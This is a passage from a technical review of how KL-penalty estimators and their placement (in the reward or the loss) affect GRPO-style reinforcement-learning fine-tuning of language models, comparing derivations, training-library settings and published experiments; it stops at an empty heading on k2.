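Nobody in this literature disputes the algebra, but there is disagreement about what to conclude from it. Tang and Munos describe k3 in the loss as "a bug rather than a design". They say the developers wanted a reverse-KL penalty but copied a formula meant for measurement and got a forward-KL penalty by accident. In an online essay, Liu argues more generally that choosing a KL loss by how well it estimates a value is a "category error", because the optimiser uses only the gradient. Liu's example is GRPO.

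Zhang and colleagues treat the direction of the KL as a design choice, along with the estimator and whether the KL is normalised. For each combination they derive a loss with the matching gradient. They also show that k3 is exactly the unnormalised reverse KL, which applies to quantities that need not sum to one and has an extra term for the difference in total mass, $\sum \pi_{\text{ref}} - \sum \pi$. The control variate $r - 1$ is that term. A language model's probabilities always sum to one, so the mass term and its full gradient are zero, and the result doesn't justify the forward gradient. Zhang and colleagues also criticise GRPO's penalty for lacking an importance weight on k3. On fresh samples that weight is the same factor of 1 that Zhang and Ba use, and including it turns the gradient back to the reverse KL. Their position is thus closer to that of Tang and Munos than the word "design"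 suggests.

Others like k3's forward-KL gradient regardless of its origin. Because that gradient has worked well, Zhang and Ba ask whether the forward KL restrains training as well as the reverse KL does. In their search experiments it did better, unless they added another term to the reverse KL. Li and colleagues also prefer the forward KL, which they say keeps what the original model knew. These arguments are about the forward KL itself, so they support K5 or an exact forward KL as much as they support k3.

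Shah and colleagues argue that the unbiased gradient should be the default, because a step that is not the gradient of the intended objective leads to unintended optima, and an update rule that is not the gradient of any objective may not converge. The first argument assumes that the developer wanted the reverse KL. The second is a reasonable concern about k3 in the loss, but it applies equally to k2 in the loss and to an exact token-level reverse KL, since their gradients also omit each token's effect on the text that follows.

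Tang and Munos are probably right about the history. Schulman chose $r - 1$ to reduce noise, GRPO's published objective uses the reverse KL, and DeepSeek has since corrected the estimator, saying the change removes systematic errors. This history doesn't show that the forward KL is a worse penalty, because that depends on how models trained with each penalty turn out.

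## What does the penalty in GRPO and in common training libraries compute?

The gradients in the previous section assume fresh samples and an estimate that goes straight into the reward or the loss. But training code rescales rewards, limits the size of each update, divides by the length of the response and reuses samples from a slightly older policy. GRPO does all of these, and each one changes the penalty's effect on the model.

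### GRPO's objective, step by step

For each prompt, the program samples a group of $G$ responses $y_1, \dots, y_G$ from $\pi_{\text{old}}$, a copy of the policy from before the current round of updates, and gives each response a reward $R_i$. GRPO then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|} \Big\{\min\big[\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big] - \beta\,\big(r_{i,t}-1-\log r_{i,t}\big)\Big\}\right].$$

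In this formula $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in response $i$, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the current policy's probability for a token divided by the old copy's. As before, $r_{i,t}$ is the reference's probability divided by the current policy's. The advantage $A_i$ measures how much better a response did than the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. PPO trains a second network to predict rewards, and *DeepSeekMath* (2024) replaced it with the group's average. Every token in a response gets the same advantage. If one answer in four is right, $\mu = 0.25$ and $\sigma \approx 0.433$, so the right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.

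The penalty sits outside this step, so the program divides the reward by $\sigma$ but not the KL. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* works out the consequence for rewards of 0 or 1. Let $p$ be the probability that the policy answers a prompt correctly. With a very large group, $\sigma = \sqrt{p(1-p)}$, and the average reward gradient is

$$\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla\big[2\arcsin\sqrt{p}\,\big].$$

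GRPO therefore weighs the KL against $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, whereas the standard objective weighs it against the pass rate $p$. The slope of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ is at least 2, so a given $\beta$ restrains the policy at most half as strongly as in the standard objective. The effective coefficient is $0.5\beta$ at a pass rate of 50% and about $0.1\beta$ at 1%. The penalty is weakest on prompts that the policy nearly always fails or nearly always solves.

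The clip limits the reward term. For a response with a positive advantage, the bracket stops growing once $\rho$ passes $1 + \varepsilon$, and its gradient becomes zero. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the reward term stops raising a token's probability once the token is 20% more likely than when it was sampled. The k3 term is not clipped, so it continues to affect the token's probability. On the first update after sampling, $\rho = 1$ for every token, so the clip has no effect.

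The last step divides by response length, so a token in a 100-token response counts ten times as much as a token in a 1,000-token response. The division scales reward and penalty equally, so the balance between them within one response stays the same. However, it breaks a cancellation that the previous section relied on. The gradient of k1 in the loss, $\nabla \log \pi$, averages to zero only if its weight doesn't depend on which token the policy picks, and that choice affects the final length of the response. With the division, k1 in the loss has the average gradient $\beta\,\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[1/|y|]$, which training reduces by making responses longer. k3 is affected less because its weight, $1 - r$, is zero wherever the policy and the reference agree.

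DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO, instead divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so every token counts equally. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) gives the formula. Shah and colleagues similarly divided by the number of tokens in the batch.

### What a token-level loss leaves out

As the previous section noted, a penalty in the loss gives only part of the gradient of the sequence-level KL, even with fresh samples and the right estimator. Write $\delta_s = \log \frac{\pi(y_s \mid y_{<s})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_s \mid y_{<s})}$ for the log-ratio at position $s$. The gradient of the sequence-level reverse KL is

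$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \nabla \log \pi(y_t \mid y_{<t}) \sum_s \delta_s\Big].$$

When the policy draws token $t$, the log-ratios at earlier positions are already fixed, so for $s < t$ the products average to zero. Tang and Munos split what remains into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \delta_t\, \nabla \log \pi(y_t \mid y_{<t})\Big] + \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \Big(\sum_{s>t} \delta_s\Big) \nabla \log \pi(y_t \mid y_{<t})\Big].$$

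The left-hand part is the sum of the token-level reverse-KL gradients, which k2 in the loss provides. The right-hand part is the effect of each token on the KL of the text that follows it, which no token-level loss includes.

To see how large the missing part is, suppose the policy starts a response with A 90% of the time and with B 10% of the time, while the reference starts with each half the time. The two models agree after A, but after B the KL over the rest of the response is $K$ nats. With respect to the logit for A, the token-level gradient is $0.09 \ln 9 \approx 0.198$ and the missing part is $-0.09K$. In the two-token example from earlier sections, $K \approx 0.37$, so the full gradient is 0.165 and the token-level gradient is about a fifth too large.

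Now suppose the response continues for 100 tokens after B, with a KL of 0.05 nats at each. Then $K = 5$ and the full gradient is −0.25. The sign flips once $K$ exceeds $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$. The token-level penalty raises the probability of B because B is rarer than under the reference model, while the sequence-level penalty lowers it further because the policy diverges from the reference model in responses that start with B. The two gradients differ only if the expected later KL depends on the current token, since otherwise the part missing from the token-level gradient averages to zero.

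The remedy is to weight each token by the sum of the log-ratios from its own position to the end of the response, $\sum_{s \ge t} \delta_s$, often called the KL to go. This has the same average as weighting every token by the log-ratio of the whole response, but it drops almost half of the products, which only added noise. Tang and Munos tested it by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, with the KL as the only objective. The full gradient reduced the sequence-level KL faster than the best token-level loss. Using the KL to go, or subtracting the average log-ratio of the other samples, made it faster still. Putting k3 in the loss did little to reduce the reverse KL. The two models start far apart in this test, so the differences are probably smaller for a policy that stays close to its reference.

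*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* derives the weight for any token penalty $f(r)$. Differentiating the average of $\sum_s f(r_s)$ over the policy's samples, and dropping the past terms as above, gives token $t$ the weight

$$\sum_{s \ge t} f(r_s) - r_t f'(r_t).$$

For k3, where $f(r) = r - 1 - \log r$, the weight is $-\log r_t$ plus the sum of the k3 values at later positions. Differentiating the loss alone gives only the $1 - r_t$ part of this weight.

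The method that the paper builds on this result, Future-KL Regularized Policy Optimization (FRPO), changes one line of GRPO. It computes $A_i$ from the original rewards and then subtracts the KL to go:

$$A_{i,t} = A_i - \beta \sum_{s \ge t} \delta_{i,s}.$$

The program treats $A_{i,t}$ as a constant and uses it in place of $A_i$ in the clipped term, with no separate k3 term. The change adds a running sum over log-ratios that the code already has, and takes about ten lines in total.

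The paper prefers k1 for this sum because k3 is never negative, so a sum of k3 values always pushes in the penalty direction. But the two sums have the same average, so this can't be the whole reason. A more likely problem is that the paper's k3 variant also uses k3 for the current token, where the formula above has $-\log r_t$. This brings back the term that pushes the policy away from the reference when k3 is in the reward. At $\beta = 0.01$, it did little or no harm. On 500 competition problems from the MATH dataset, the smallest model solved 84.8% within 16 attempts with the k3 variant and 85.3% with k1.

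### Samples from an older policy

GRPO samples from $\pi_{\text{old}}$ and updates $\pi$. The reward term allows for this through the ratio $\rho$, but the k3 term has no such factor. The missing factor is the importance weight that an earlier section applied to the estimates, so the penalty in the loss should be $\rho\, k_3$, the corrected form that Zhang and colleagues give. Since $\nabla \rho = \rho\, \nabla \log \pi$, differentiating it gives

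$$\nabla(\rho\, k_3) = \rho\,(r - 1 - \log r)\,\nabla \log \pi + \rho\,(1 - r)\,\nabla \log \pi = -\rho \log r\, \nabla \log \pi,$$

whose average over the old copy's tokens is the reverse-KL gradient. Besides correcting for the sampling, the weight therefore turns the forward-KL gradient of plain k3 into the reverse one, as the previous section noted for fresh samples.

In the example with the policy at (0.8, 0.2) and an even reference, if the old copy was at (0.6, 0.4), the unweighted k3 gradient is $0.6 \times 0.075 + 0.4 \times 1.2 = 0.525$, compared with 0.300 for forward KL and 0.222 for reverse KL. It is this large because the old copy sampled the rare token B, which has a large gradient, twice as often as the current policy would. With the importance weights, the average is 0.222, the reverse-KL gradient. A shift that large within one batch is unusual. If the old copy was at (0.78,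 0.22), the unweighted gradient is 0.32, only about 8% above the forward-KL gradient.

How far the old copy lags behind the current model depends on how the code uses each batch. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* split each batch of 256 prompts into four parts and used each part for one update, so the first update had fresh samples and the fourth had samples that were three updates old. Samples are older when the code goes through the same batch several times or generates them on separate machines while training continues.

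Like the estimates in the earlier section, $\rho$ does not correct for the text before the current token. The exact weight is the product of the ratios over the whole response, which is noisy. If the logarithms of the ratios are independent, each with standard deviation 0.05, the logarithm of the product over 1,000 tokens has standard deviation $0.05\sqrt{1000} \approx 1.6$, so the weights of typical responses differ by a factor of five or more. Shah and colleagues cite this noise as the reason practical code uses the token-level ratio when the KL is in the reward.

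### The corrected penalty in practice

Zhang and colleagues included the weights in a family of methods called Regularized Policy Gradient (RPG). The penalty in these methods is the unnormalised KL, which k3 estimates.

In RPG the reference is the policy from the previous iteration, which is also the policy that produced the samples. The program periodically replaces it with the current policy. One ratio, $w = \pi/\pi_{\text{old}}$, then serves both for sampling and for the KL. For a response with reward $R$, the weights on $\nabla \log \pi$ are

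$$\text{reverse: } w\,(R - \beta \log w), \qquad \text{forward: } wR - \beta\,(w - 1).$$

The forward version avoids the very large weights that k3 in GRPO puts on outputs that the policy almost never produces anymore. In RPG the samples come from the reference, so these outputs appear as often as the reference produces them, and the penalty term $\beta(w - 1)$ never falls below $-\beta$. The method also needs less memory, because the program can store the old probabilities when it samples and doesn't have to keep a reference model loaded.

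With a moving reference, though, the penalty limits how far each round of updates can move the policy but no longer ties it to the model that training started from. Over a long run, the policy can drift far from that model while the penalty stays small.

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on maths problems with responses of up to 8,000 tokens and averaged accuracy over 32 attempts per problem. The table gives accuracy at the end of training, in per cent, on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, which have 30 competition problems each. The RPG rows use the versions that treat the whole weight as a constant.

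| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 37.5 | 33.5 |
| DAPO | 54.4 | 44.7 |
| RPG, forward KL | 59.1 | 48.3 |
| RPG, reverse KL | 57.1 | 50.7 |

The gap of about 20 points between GRPO and RPG is weak evidence about the effect of the missing weight, because RPG also used a moving reference, a higher upper clip bound ($1.28$ instead of $1.2$), an extra bound on the loss for responses with negative advantages, and a filter that drops prompts the model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong. DAPO uses the same clip range and filter, so it is a fairer comparison, and RPG's gain over it is 3 to 6 points. Part of that gain may come from having a penalty at all, since *Reasoning Curriculum* gives DAPO's objective without a KL term. I expect the weight accounts for some of the gain, but these runs can't separate its effect from those of the other changes.

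### A penalty that passes through the normalisation

A developer who wants the reverse KL could put k1 in the reward, which is correct, as shown in the previous section. The group's rewards become $R_i - \beta D_i$, where $D_i = \sum_t \delta_{i,t}$ is the log-ratio of response $i$. GRPO then rescales these as it would the original rewards, subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation.

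Suppose one answer in four is right, $\beta = 0.1$, and the log-ratios are 4 nats for the right answer and 2, 1 and 1 for the others. The penalised rewards are 0.6, −0.2, −0.1 and −0.1. Their mean is 0.05 and their standard deviation 0.32, so the advantages are 1.72, −0.78, −0.47 and −0.47. The penalty cuts the right answer's reward by 40%, but its advantage is almost the same as the 1.73 it would have without the penalty, because the penalised rewards are divided by a smaller standard deviation.

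When all four answers are right, something worse happens. The penalised rewards are 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, and the advantages are −1.63, 0, 0.82 and 0.82. Because every reward is the same, the standard deviation is $\beta$ times the standard deviation of the log-ratios, and $\beta$ cancels:

$$A_i = \frac{(R - \beta D_i) - (R - \beta \bar{D})}{\beta\, \mathrm{std}(D)} = -\frac{D_i - \bar{D}}{\mathrm{std}(D)}.$$

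When the responses in a group are all right or all wrong, a penalty coefficient of 0.001 gives exactly the same advantages as a coefficient of 0.1. Without a penalty, the group would have $\sigma = 0$, and code usually skips it. With a penalty in the reward, the group produces a full-strength update based only on the log-ratios, which are noisy. These groups are common: with five responses per prompt, a policy that is right 90% of the time gets all five right in 59% of groups, and one that is right 5% of the time gets all five wrong in 77%.

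This may explain a result in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*. The paper compares four ways of handling the KL on three Qwen3 models and measures Pass@16, the share of problems for which at least one of 16 answers is correct. With the KL in the reward, training collapsed on all three models. The figures below are percentages for OlympiadBench, the paper's largest test set, which has 674 problems.

| Model | No penalty | KL in loss | KL in reward | FRPO |
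| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 57.2 | 54.9 | collapse | 59.1 |
| 4 billion | 64.3 | 72.5 | collapse | 72.2 |
| 30 billion (3 billion active) | 66.3 | 62.9 | collapse | 77.7 |

The paper instead argues that the objective $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ is not linear in the reward, so combining reward and KL before the normalisation distorts the objective. The algebra is right, but I doubt it accounts for a collapse. The paper's own derivation gives the average gradient for a prompt as $\nabla(p - \beta\,\mathrm{KL})$ divided by the standard deviation of the penalised rewards, which is the gradient of the standard objective, rescaled for each prompt. Rescaling alone would change how much each prompt counts but wouldn't push the policy in a wrong direction. However, the scale can become very large when the rewards in a group are all equal and their log-ratios are close together,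 and large noisy updates are a more plausible cause of collapse.

Shah and colleagues offer some support for this reading. They trained with k1 in the reward without trouble, using a baseline that subtracts the mean reward of the other responses and doesn't divide by anything. With that baseline, $\beta$ still sets the strength of the penalty, so in the all-correct group a coefficient a hundred times smaller gives advantages a hundred times smaller.

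FRPO's results also need some caution. Its gain on the 30-billion-parameter model is large, but on the 4-billion-parameter model the KL in the loss gave a higher average accuracy than FRPO on all six test sets, and on the smallest model it beat FRPO on two of the six by Pass@16. On AIME 2025, the 4-billion-parameter model with the KL in the loss reached a Pass@16 of 50.9%, while the 30-billion-parameter model with the same penalty reached 22.0%, barely above its 21.0% before training. Such erratic differences suggest that the runs vary for reasons unrelated to the penalty. The paper sets $\beta = 0.01$ for FRPO and lists no coefficient for the other methods, so the penalties may also have differed in strength.

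The two placements also behave differently under clipping. When the penalty is part of the advantage, the clip applies to the combined value, so a token with a positive advantage gets no gradient from the reward or the KL once it has become 20% more likely than at sampling. When the penalty is in the loss, it continues to act on that token. This difference matters more the more often a program reuses a batch.

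| Placement | Penalty weight on token $t$ | Divided by the group's standard deviation? | Clipped? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| k3 in loss, as in GRPO | $\beta(1 - r_t)$ | no | no |
| k1 in reward, mean subtracted | $\beta D_i$ less a baseline | no | if the code clips |
| k1 in reward, GRPO advantage | $\beta D_i$ less a baseline | yes | yes |
| KL to go, as in FRPO | $\beta \sum_{s \ge t} \delta_s$ | no | yes |

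$\beta$ therefore has four different meanings, so a value from a paper that uses one placement is a poor guide for code that uses another.

Some code combines a KL in the reward with generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which uses a value network to predict the reward still to come at each token. If each token's log-ratio is included in that token's reward, the predictions include the KL to go, so the gradient includes the missing part without a separate correction. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* reports that GRPO's advantage worked better than GAE in a test on the 30-billion-parameter model when both included the future KL.

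### What the training libraries offer

Most developers choose these options through a library's settings. For three libraries, Shah and colleagues list recommended settings, not defaults, that produce k1 in the reward. The table adds information about the libraries from the other papers and from TorchRL's documentation. These descriptions date from 2025 and 2026, and library settings change between releases.

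| Library | KL penalty | Described by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| verl | Reverse KL by default. `algorithm.use_kl_in_reward=True` with `algorithm.kl_penalty="kl"` gives k1 in the reward. Also has k3+. | Shah and colleagues; *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* |
| OpenRLHF | `kl_estimator="k1"`, with `use_kl_loss` left unset, gives k1 in the reward. | Shah and colleagues |
| SkyRL | `trainer.algorithm.kl_estimator_type="k1"` with `trainer.algorithm.use_kl_in_reward=True` gives k1 in the reward. | Shah and colleagues |
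| TRL | Token-level KL in the loss, as of June 2025. | Tang and Munos |
| TorchRL | A function for per-token k3, `k3_kl_token_estimate`, valid as a KL estimate only on fresh samples. | its documentation |
| Prime-RL | Had a KL term in the loss and seems to have removed it. | Shah and colleagues |

The setting that puts k1 in the reward is safe only with a suitable advantage estimator. The fresh-sample experiments by Shah and colleagues and those in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* both used verl, but one group found the KL in the reward stable and the other found that it collapsed. The clearest difference between their set-ups is whether the advantage is divided by the standard deviation. A developer who turns on `use_kl_in_reward` should check which advantage estimator is in use.

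A short test shows which penalty an installed version computes. The test sets every reward in a small batch to zero and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the log-probability of one sampled token for which $r = 2$. After dividing out $\beta$ and any length factor, a result of 1 means k1 in the loss, −1 means k3 in the loss, and −0.69 means k2 or one of the corrected versions of k3. If the result changes when the log-ratios of later tokens change, the penalty is in the reward or in the advantage. If doubling $\beta$ leaves the undivided gradient unchanged, the penalty passes through the group normalisation, and the coefficient has no effect on groups whose rewards are all equal.

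## Which estimator and placement work best in experiments?

The gradients imply that k1 in the loss adds only noise and that k3 in the reward can push the policy away from the reference. Training runs support both predictions. Studies disagree about the two placements that do restrain the policy, k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss. Shah and colleagues found k1 in the reward better on every test they ran. Tang and Munos found almost no difference between k3 in the loss and a correct gradient when they trained with a reward. Zhang and Ba recommend keeping the KL out of the reward for long reasoning tasks. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what each study held equal when comparing methods.

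### Two placements that fail

Shah and colleagues ran the most systematic test of placements. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 7,500 training questions of MATH, rewarding correct final answers and sampling five responses per prompt. The reference was the initial model. They tried k1 and k3 in the reward and in the loss at $\beta$ = 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1, and tracked accuracy on MATH's 5,000 test questions during training.

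Putting k1 in the loss should give the same result as training with no penalty, because the extra gradient averages to zero. It did when training was stable, but Llama was unstable at $\beta$ = 0.05, 0.3 and 1, and stable at 0.1. Qwen was unstable at $\beta = 1$, and its training at 0.1 is described as stable in the paper's text but unstable in a figure caption.

A zero-mean gradient can do harm when there are few samples per prompt. If one of five responses is right, subtracting the mean reward of the other four gives it a weight of 1 and each wrong response a weight of −0.25. Putting k1 in the loss subtracts $\beta$ from every weight, so at $\beta = 1$ they become 0 and −1.25. The update then lowers the wrong responses without raising the right one, so probability moves to text that nobody has scored. This extra push would cancel over very many samples, but five per prompt are too few.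 At $\beta = 0.05$ the weights are 0.95 and −0.30, which is close to normal, so this effect does not explain why Llama was unstable there and stable at 0.1. Chance differences between training runs probably do, and they matter for reading the smaller gaps below.

k3 in the reward was worse. Both models collapsed, completely or partly, at all four values of $\beta$. This fits the gradient, which at a distance from the reference pays the policy for abandoning tokens that the reference likes.

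### k1 in the reward against k3 in the loss

Both of the other placements trained stably. To compare them, Shah and colleagues tested the finished models on two sets of maths problems, MATH500 and the harder MATH², and on college physics, chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark. They averaged over 32 sampled answers per question and three evaluation seeds. At $\beta = 0.05$, k1 in the reward beat k3 in the loss by these average relative margins:

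| Model | Maths (in-domain) | Science (out-of-domain) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.21% | 19.06% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.94% | 3.65% |

The margins are relative, so a gain of 19% would lift a score of 40% to about 48%. Shah and colleagues conclude that an unbiased gradient gives better out-of-distribution performance, but where the gain appears differs between their two models, and only one has the large out-of-domain gain.

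The seeds vary only the evaluation, so they show how much a finished model's score varies, not how much a second training run would differ. The evaluation also sampled answers at temperature 1, as in training, so the model drew tokens from its full distribution. A policy that spreads its probability more widely makes more mistakes under this kind of sampling. The k1 runs ended with lower entropy than the k3 runs, so some of their lead might disappear if each model gave only its most likely answer. Shah and colleagues say, however, that the entropy figures do not directly explain the gap.

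They also tested the claim that putting an estimate in both the reward and the loss restores the full gradient. They trained Qwen on MATH for 150 steps at $\beta = 0.1$ with k1 in both places, k3 in both places, k1 in the reward alone and k3 in the loss alone. The first three have the correct average gradient, up to a normalising factor, and all three beat k3 in the loss alone. This is better evidence than the main comparison because three implementations of one objective gave similar results. k1 in the reward alone did best on maths, and k3 in both places did best on the science questions. These two optimise the same thing on average, so the difference between them gives a rough idea of the noise in the other comparisons.

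The penalty may not help when the reward is reliable. In a separate experiment, Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 15,000 generated problems to predict a program's output from its input, or its input from its output. They used $\beta = 0.1$ and four responses per prompt, each up to 4,096 tokens. The run with no penalty did best, while k1 in the loss and k3 in the reward tended to hurt. On MATH, accuracy fell as $\beta$ rose for both stable placements. The code test used only held-out problems of the same kind, so it would not have shown any loss of other abilities.

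### Training on old samples

In large training runs, some machines generate responses while others update the model, so the responses come from a copy of the policy that is several updates old. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on samples that lagged by up to 5, 10 or 20 updates. The task was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. They computed the advantage with Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that divides by neither the group's standard deviation nor the response length, and set $\beta$ to only 0.005.

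At these lags, training became unstable without a penalty, with k1 in the loss, or with k3 in the reward. It stayed stable with k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss. Qwen2.5-7B trained on MATH with a lag of 10 showed the same pattern, and its final model with k1 in the reward beat the one with k3 in the loss on every evaluation set. So the penalty helped here, where the updates were less reliable, although it hurt performance on the code task.

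Old samples also turn k1 in the loss from a source of noise into an active push. Its gradient, $\nabla \log \pi$, averages to zero only over the current policy's own samples. Over samples from an old copy, the average is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{old}}}\big[\nabla \log \pi(y)\big] = -\nabla\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}} \Vert \pi),$$

and training that descends this gradient raises the KL between the old copy and the policy. In the two-token example with the old copy at (0.6, 0.4) and the policy at (0.8, 0.2), the gradient on A's logit is $0.6 \times 0.2 - 0.4 \times 0.8 = -0.20$. The update therefore raises A further, away from both the old copy and the even reference. Once the policy has moved at all, the penalty drives it on in the same direction.

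This is consistent with a smaller test in which Shah and colleagues generated batches of 1,024 and updated on 256 at a time. k1 in the reward stayed stable, but k1 in the loss and k3 in the reward were even more unstable than with fresh samples. An importance weight would remove the push, but code that puts the penalty in the loss usually omits the weight.

### Why equal β does not mean an equal hold

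Shah and colleagues compared k1 in the reward with k3 in the loss at the same $\beta$, but the same coefficient on a reverse KL and a forward KL does not keep the policy equally close to the reference. The three-answer example from earlier shows how much this can matter. The reference gives the wrong answer a probability of 0.70 and the two right answers 0.25 and 0.05. For each of the four values of $\beta$ that Shah and colleagues used, the table gives the accuracy and the reverse KL of the best policy under each exact penalty. The last column gives the reverse-KL coefficient that would produce the same policy as the forward penalty.

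| $\beta$ | Reverse KL penalty | Forward KL penalty | Equivalent reverse $\beta$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 100.0%, 1.20 nats | 96.6%, 1.02 nats | 0.24 |
| 0.1 | 99.99%, 1.20 nats | 93.2%, 0.90 nats | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 92.3%, 0.87 nats | 81.1%, 0.56 nats | 0.43 |
| 1 | 53.8%, 0.12 nats | 54.8%, 0.13 nats | 0.96 |

At $\beta = 0.05$, the forward penalty acts like a reverse penalty nearly five times as strong, so its policy stays closer to the reference and answers correctly less often. A comparison at equal $\beta$ would therefore favor the reverse penalty, although the forward penalty with a smaller coefficient could reach the same policy.

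The runs by Shah and colleagues show signs of this. They measured the sequence-level forward KL from the reference at several points in Qwen's training, on MATH and on MMLU biology questions. It was lower with k3 in the loss, so by this measure the k3 runs had moved less from the reference. Accuracy fell in both placements as the penalty grew stronger, so a model held closer to the reference would be expected to score lower regardless of the quality of its gradient.

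Strength cannot be the whole explanation, however. In the example the two penalties are almost the same at $\beta = 1$, yet Shah and colleagues report k1 in the reward ahead for Qwen at 0.3 and 1 as well. Strength also does not explain the runs with a lag of 10 well. At $\beta = 0.005$ the best policy in the example is right 99.7% of the time even with the forward penalty, so the difference in strength has little effect on accuracy. Old samples can make k3's gradient on rare tokens much too large, as an earlier section showed, and this may have hurt the k3 run with that lag. Still, the example treats a response as a single choice and assumes that training reaches the optimum, and neither may hold for a run of 250 steps on real text.

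### Comparing at equal KL

In the Llama experiment described earlier, Tang and Munos plotted reward against KL, so a method could not look better just because its policy drifted further. They trained on the same 7,500 MATH questions, with four samples per gradient estimate. At $\beta = 0.001$, k3 in the loss and the correct reverse-KL gradient traced similar curves. At every $\beta$, k1 in the loss gave the least reward for a given KL, as expected from a penalty that does not constrain the policy. With the placements that do constrain it, a larger $\beta$ gave more reward at the same KL.

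They attribute the similarity to the small distances. The example suggests another reason, which applies at any distance. When rewards are only 0 or 1, the best policy under either penalty multiplies the probability of every right answer by one number and that of every wrong answer by another. Only one such policy exists for a given accuracy, so both penalties produce the same curve of accuracy against KL, and $\beta$ only determines where on that curve the policy falls.

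Over many prompts, the curves can separate a little because the conversion between the two coefficients depends on how hard the prompt is. At $\beta = 0.1$, the forward penalty acts like a reverse penalty with a coefficient of 0.15 on a question that the reference gets right 1% of the time, and 0.40 on a question that it gets right 90% of the time. The forward penalty therefore constrains the policy relatively more on easy questions.

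So the two studies don't contradict each other on this point. Shah and colleagues show that k1 in the reward scores higher at a given coefficient, and Tang and Munos show that the direction of the KL hardly changes the reward reached at a given amount of drift. But Tang and Munos plotted reward on the training questions, so there could be a difference on other subjects, where Shah and colleagues found Qwen's largest gain.

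### When the policy starts far from its reference

The results differ when the two models are far apart. In the distillation experiment described earlier, Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter student to imitate a 70-billion-parameter teacher, with four samples per estimate. Using k3 in the loss barely reduced the reverse KL, while k2's token-level gradient reduced it more and the sequence-level gradients reduced it most.

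This is partly due to the metric, since the plots show reverse KL, which k3 in the loss does not target. But the difference in direction is a weak explanation by itself, because forward and reverse KL both reach zero when the student matches the teacher. In the 100-option test, k3 in the loss did lower the reverse KL, but more slowly than the correct gradient did.

Noise is probably the larger problem. Consider a policy at (0.99, 0.01) with an even reference, a crude model of a student that rarely produces something its teacher often does. A batch of four samples contains no B 96% of the time, and in those batches k3 in the loss gives a gradient about 28% weaker than k2's. Nearly all of k3's correction comes from the other 4% of batches, where its gradient is more than ten times larger than k2's. Training code commonly caps the size of each update, which would remove most of that correction.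 The effect should be worse in language, where the teacher may favour many tokens that the student almost never produces.

The distillation results are therefore better evidence about gradient quality when the two distributions are far apart than about reinforcement learning near a reference. They are still relevant to long runs, in which the policy may end up far from where it started.

### The case for a token-level loss on long tasks

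Unlike Shah and colleagues, Zhang and Ba argue that the KL penalty should be token-level and in the loss, even though the standard objective implies the sequence-level version. Putting the KL in the reward penalizes each token for all the divergence that follows it, which they argue doesn't help when chains of reasoning are long and rewards are reliable.

Their evidence comes from the search-engine experiment described earlier. Average accuracy was 5.9% before training and 31.2% after training with ordinary GRPO. WARP, which uses a moving-average reference and puts a sequence-level KL in the reward, reached only 10.6%. Their method also uses a moving-average reference but puts k3 in the loss, and it reached 34.8%.

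This comparison is weaker than the size of the gap suggests. WARP is a separate algorithm, so its result may reflect other differences from GRPO, and 10.6% is so close to the starting point that it looks more like a failed run than an effect of the KL. A run with k1 in the reward and everything else as in the paper's method would test the claim directly. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, discussed in the last section, found that even GRPO collapsed with the KL in the reward, most plausibly because of how GRPO rescales rewards.

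It is still reasonable to expect the noise from a k1 penalty in the reward to matter more for longer responses. Suppose the token-level KL is 0.01 nats and the log-ratios are independent and normal. The total log-ratio then averages about 10 nats with a standard deviation of 4.5 for a response of 1,000 tokens, and 40 nats with a standard deviation of 8.9 for one of 4,000 tokens. At $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.45 to the reward for the shorter response and 0.89 for the longer one, while the task reward is either 0 or 1. Shah and colleagues limited MATH responses to 1,024 tokens. Their runs with longer responses either used a much smaller $\beta$ or did best with no penalty, so their evidence for k1 in the reward is strongest on short answers.

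Another pair of runs by Zhang and Ba gives clearer evidence about the effect of noise. Their top-k forward KL has the same average gradient for each token as k3 in the loss, so a given $\beta$ means the same thing in both. Replacing k3 with the top-k version gave the rise from 34.8% to 42.3% reported earlier. Dropping the sampled tail token barely changed that result, so most of the benefit came from computing the likely tokens' terms exactly. On this task at least, reducing the noise of a token-level forward KL gained 7.5 points, more than twice the 3.6 points gained by moving from a fixed reference to a moving one.

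Zhang and Ba also found that a small positive $\beta$ was needed to prevent collapse when they trained all of the model's weights. This conflicts with the result on the code task, where training without a penalty worked best. The runs differ in model, task and algorithm, and neither set of results isolates the cause of the difference.

### k2 in the loss

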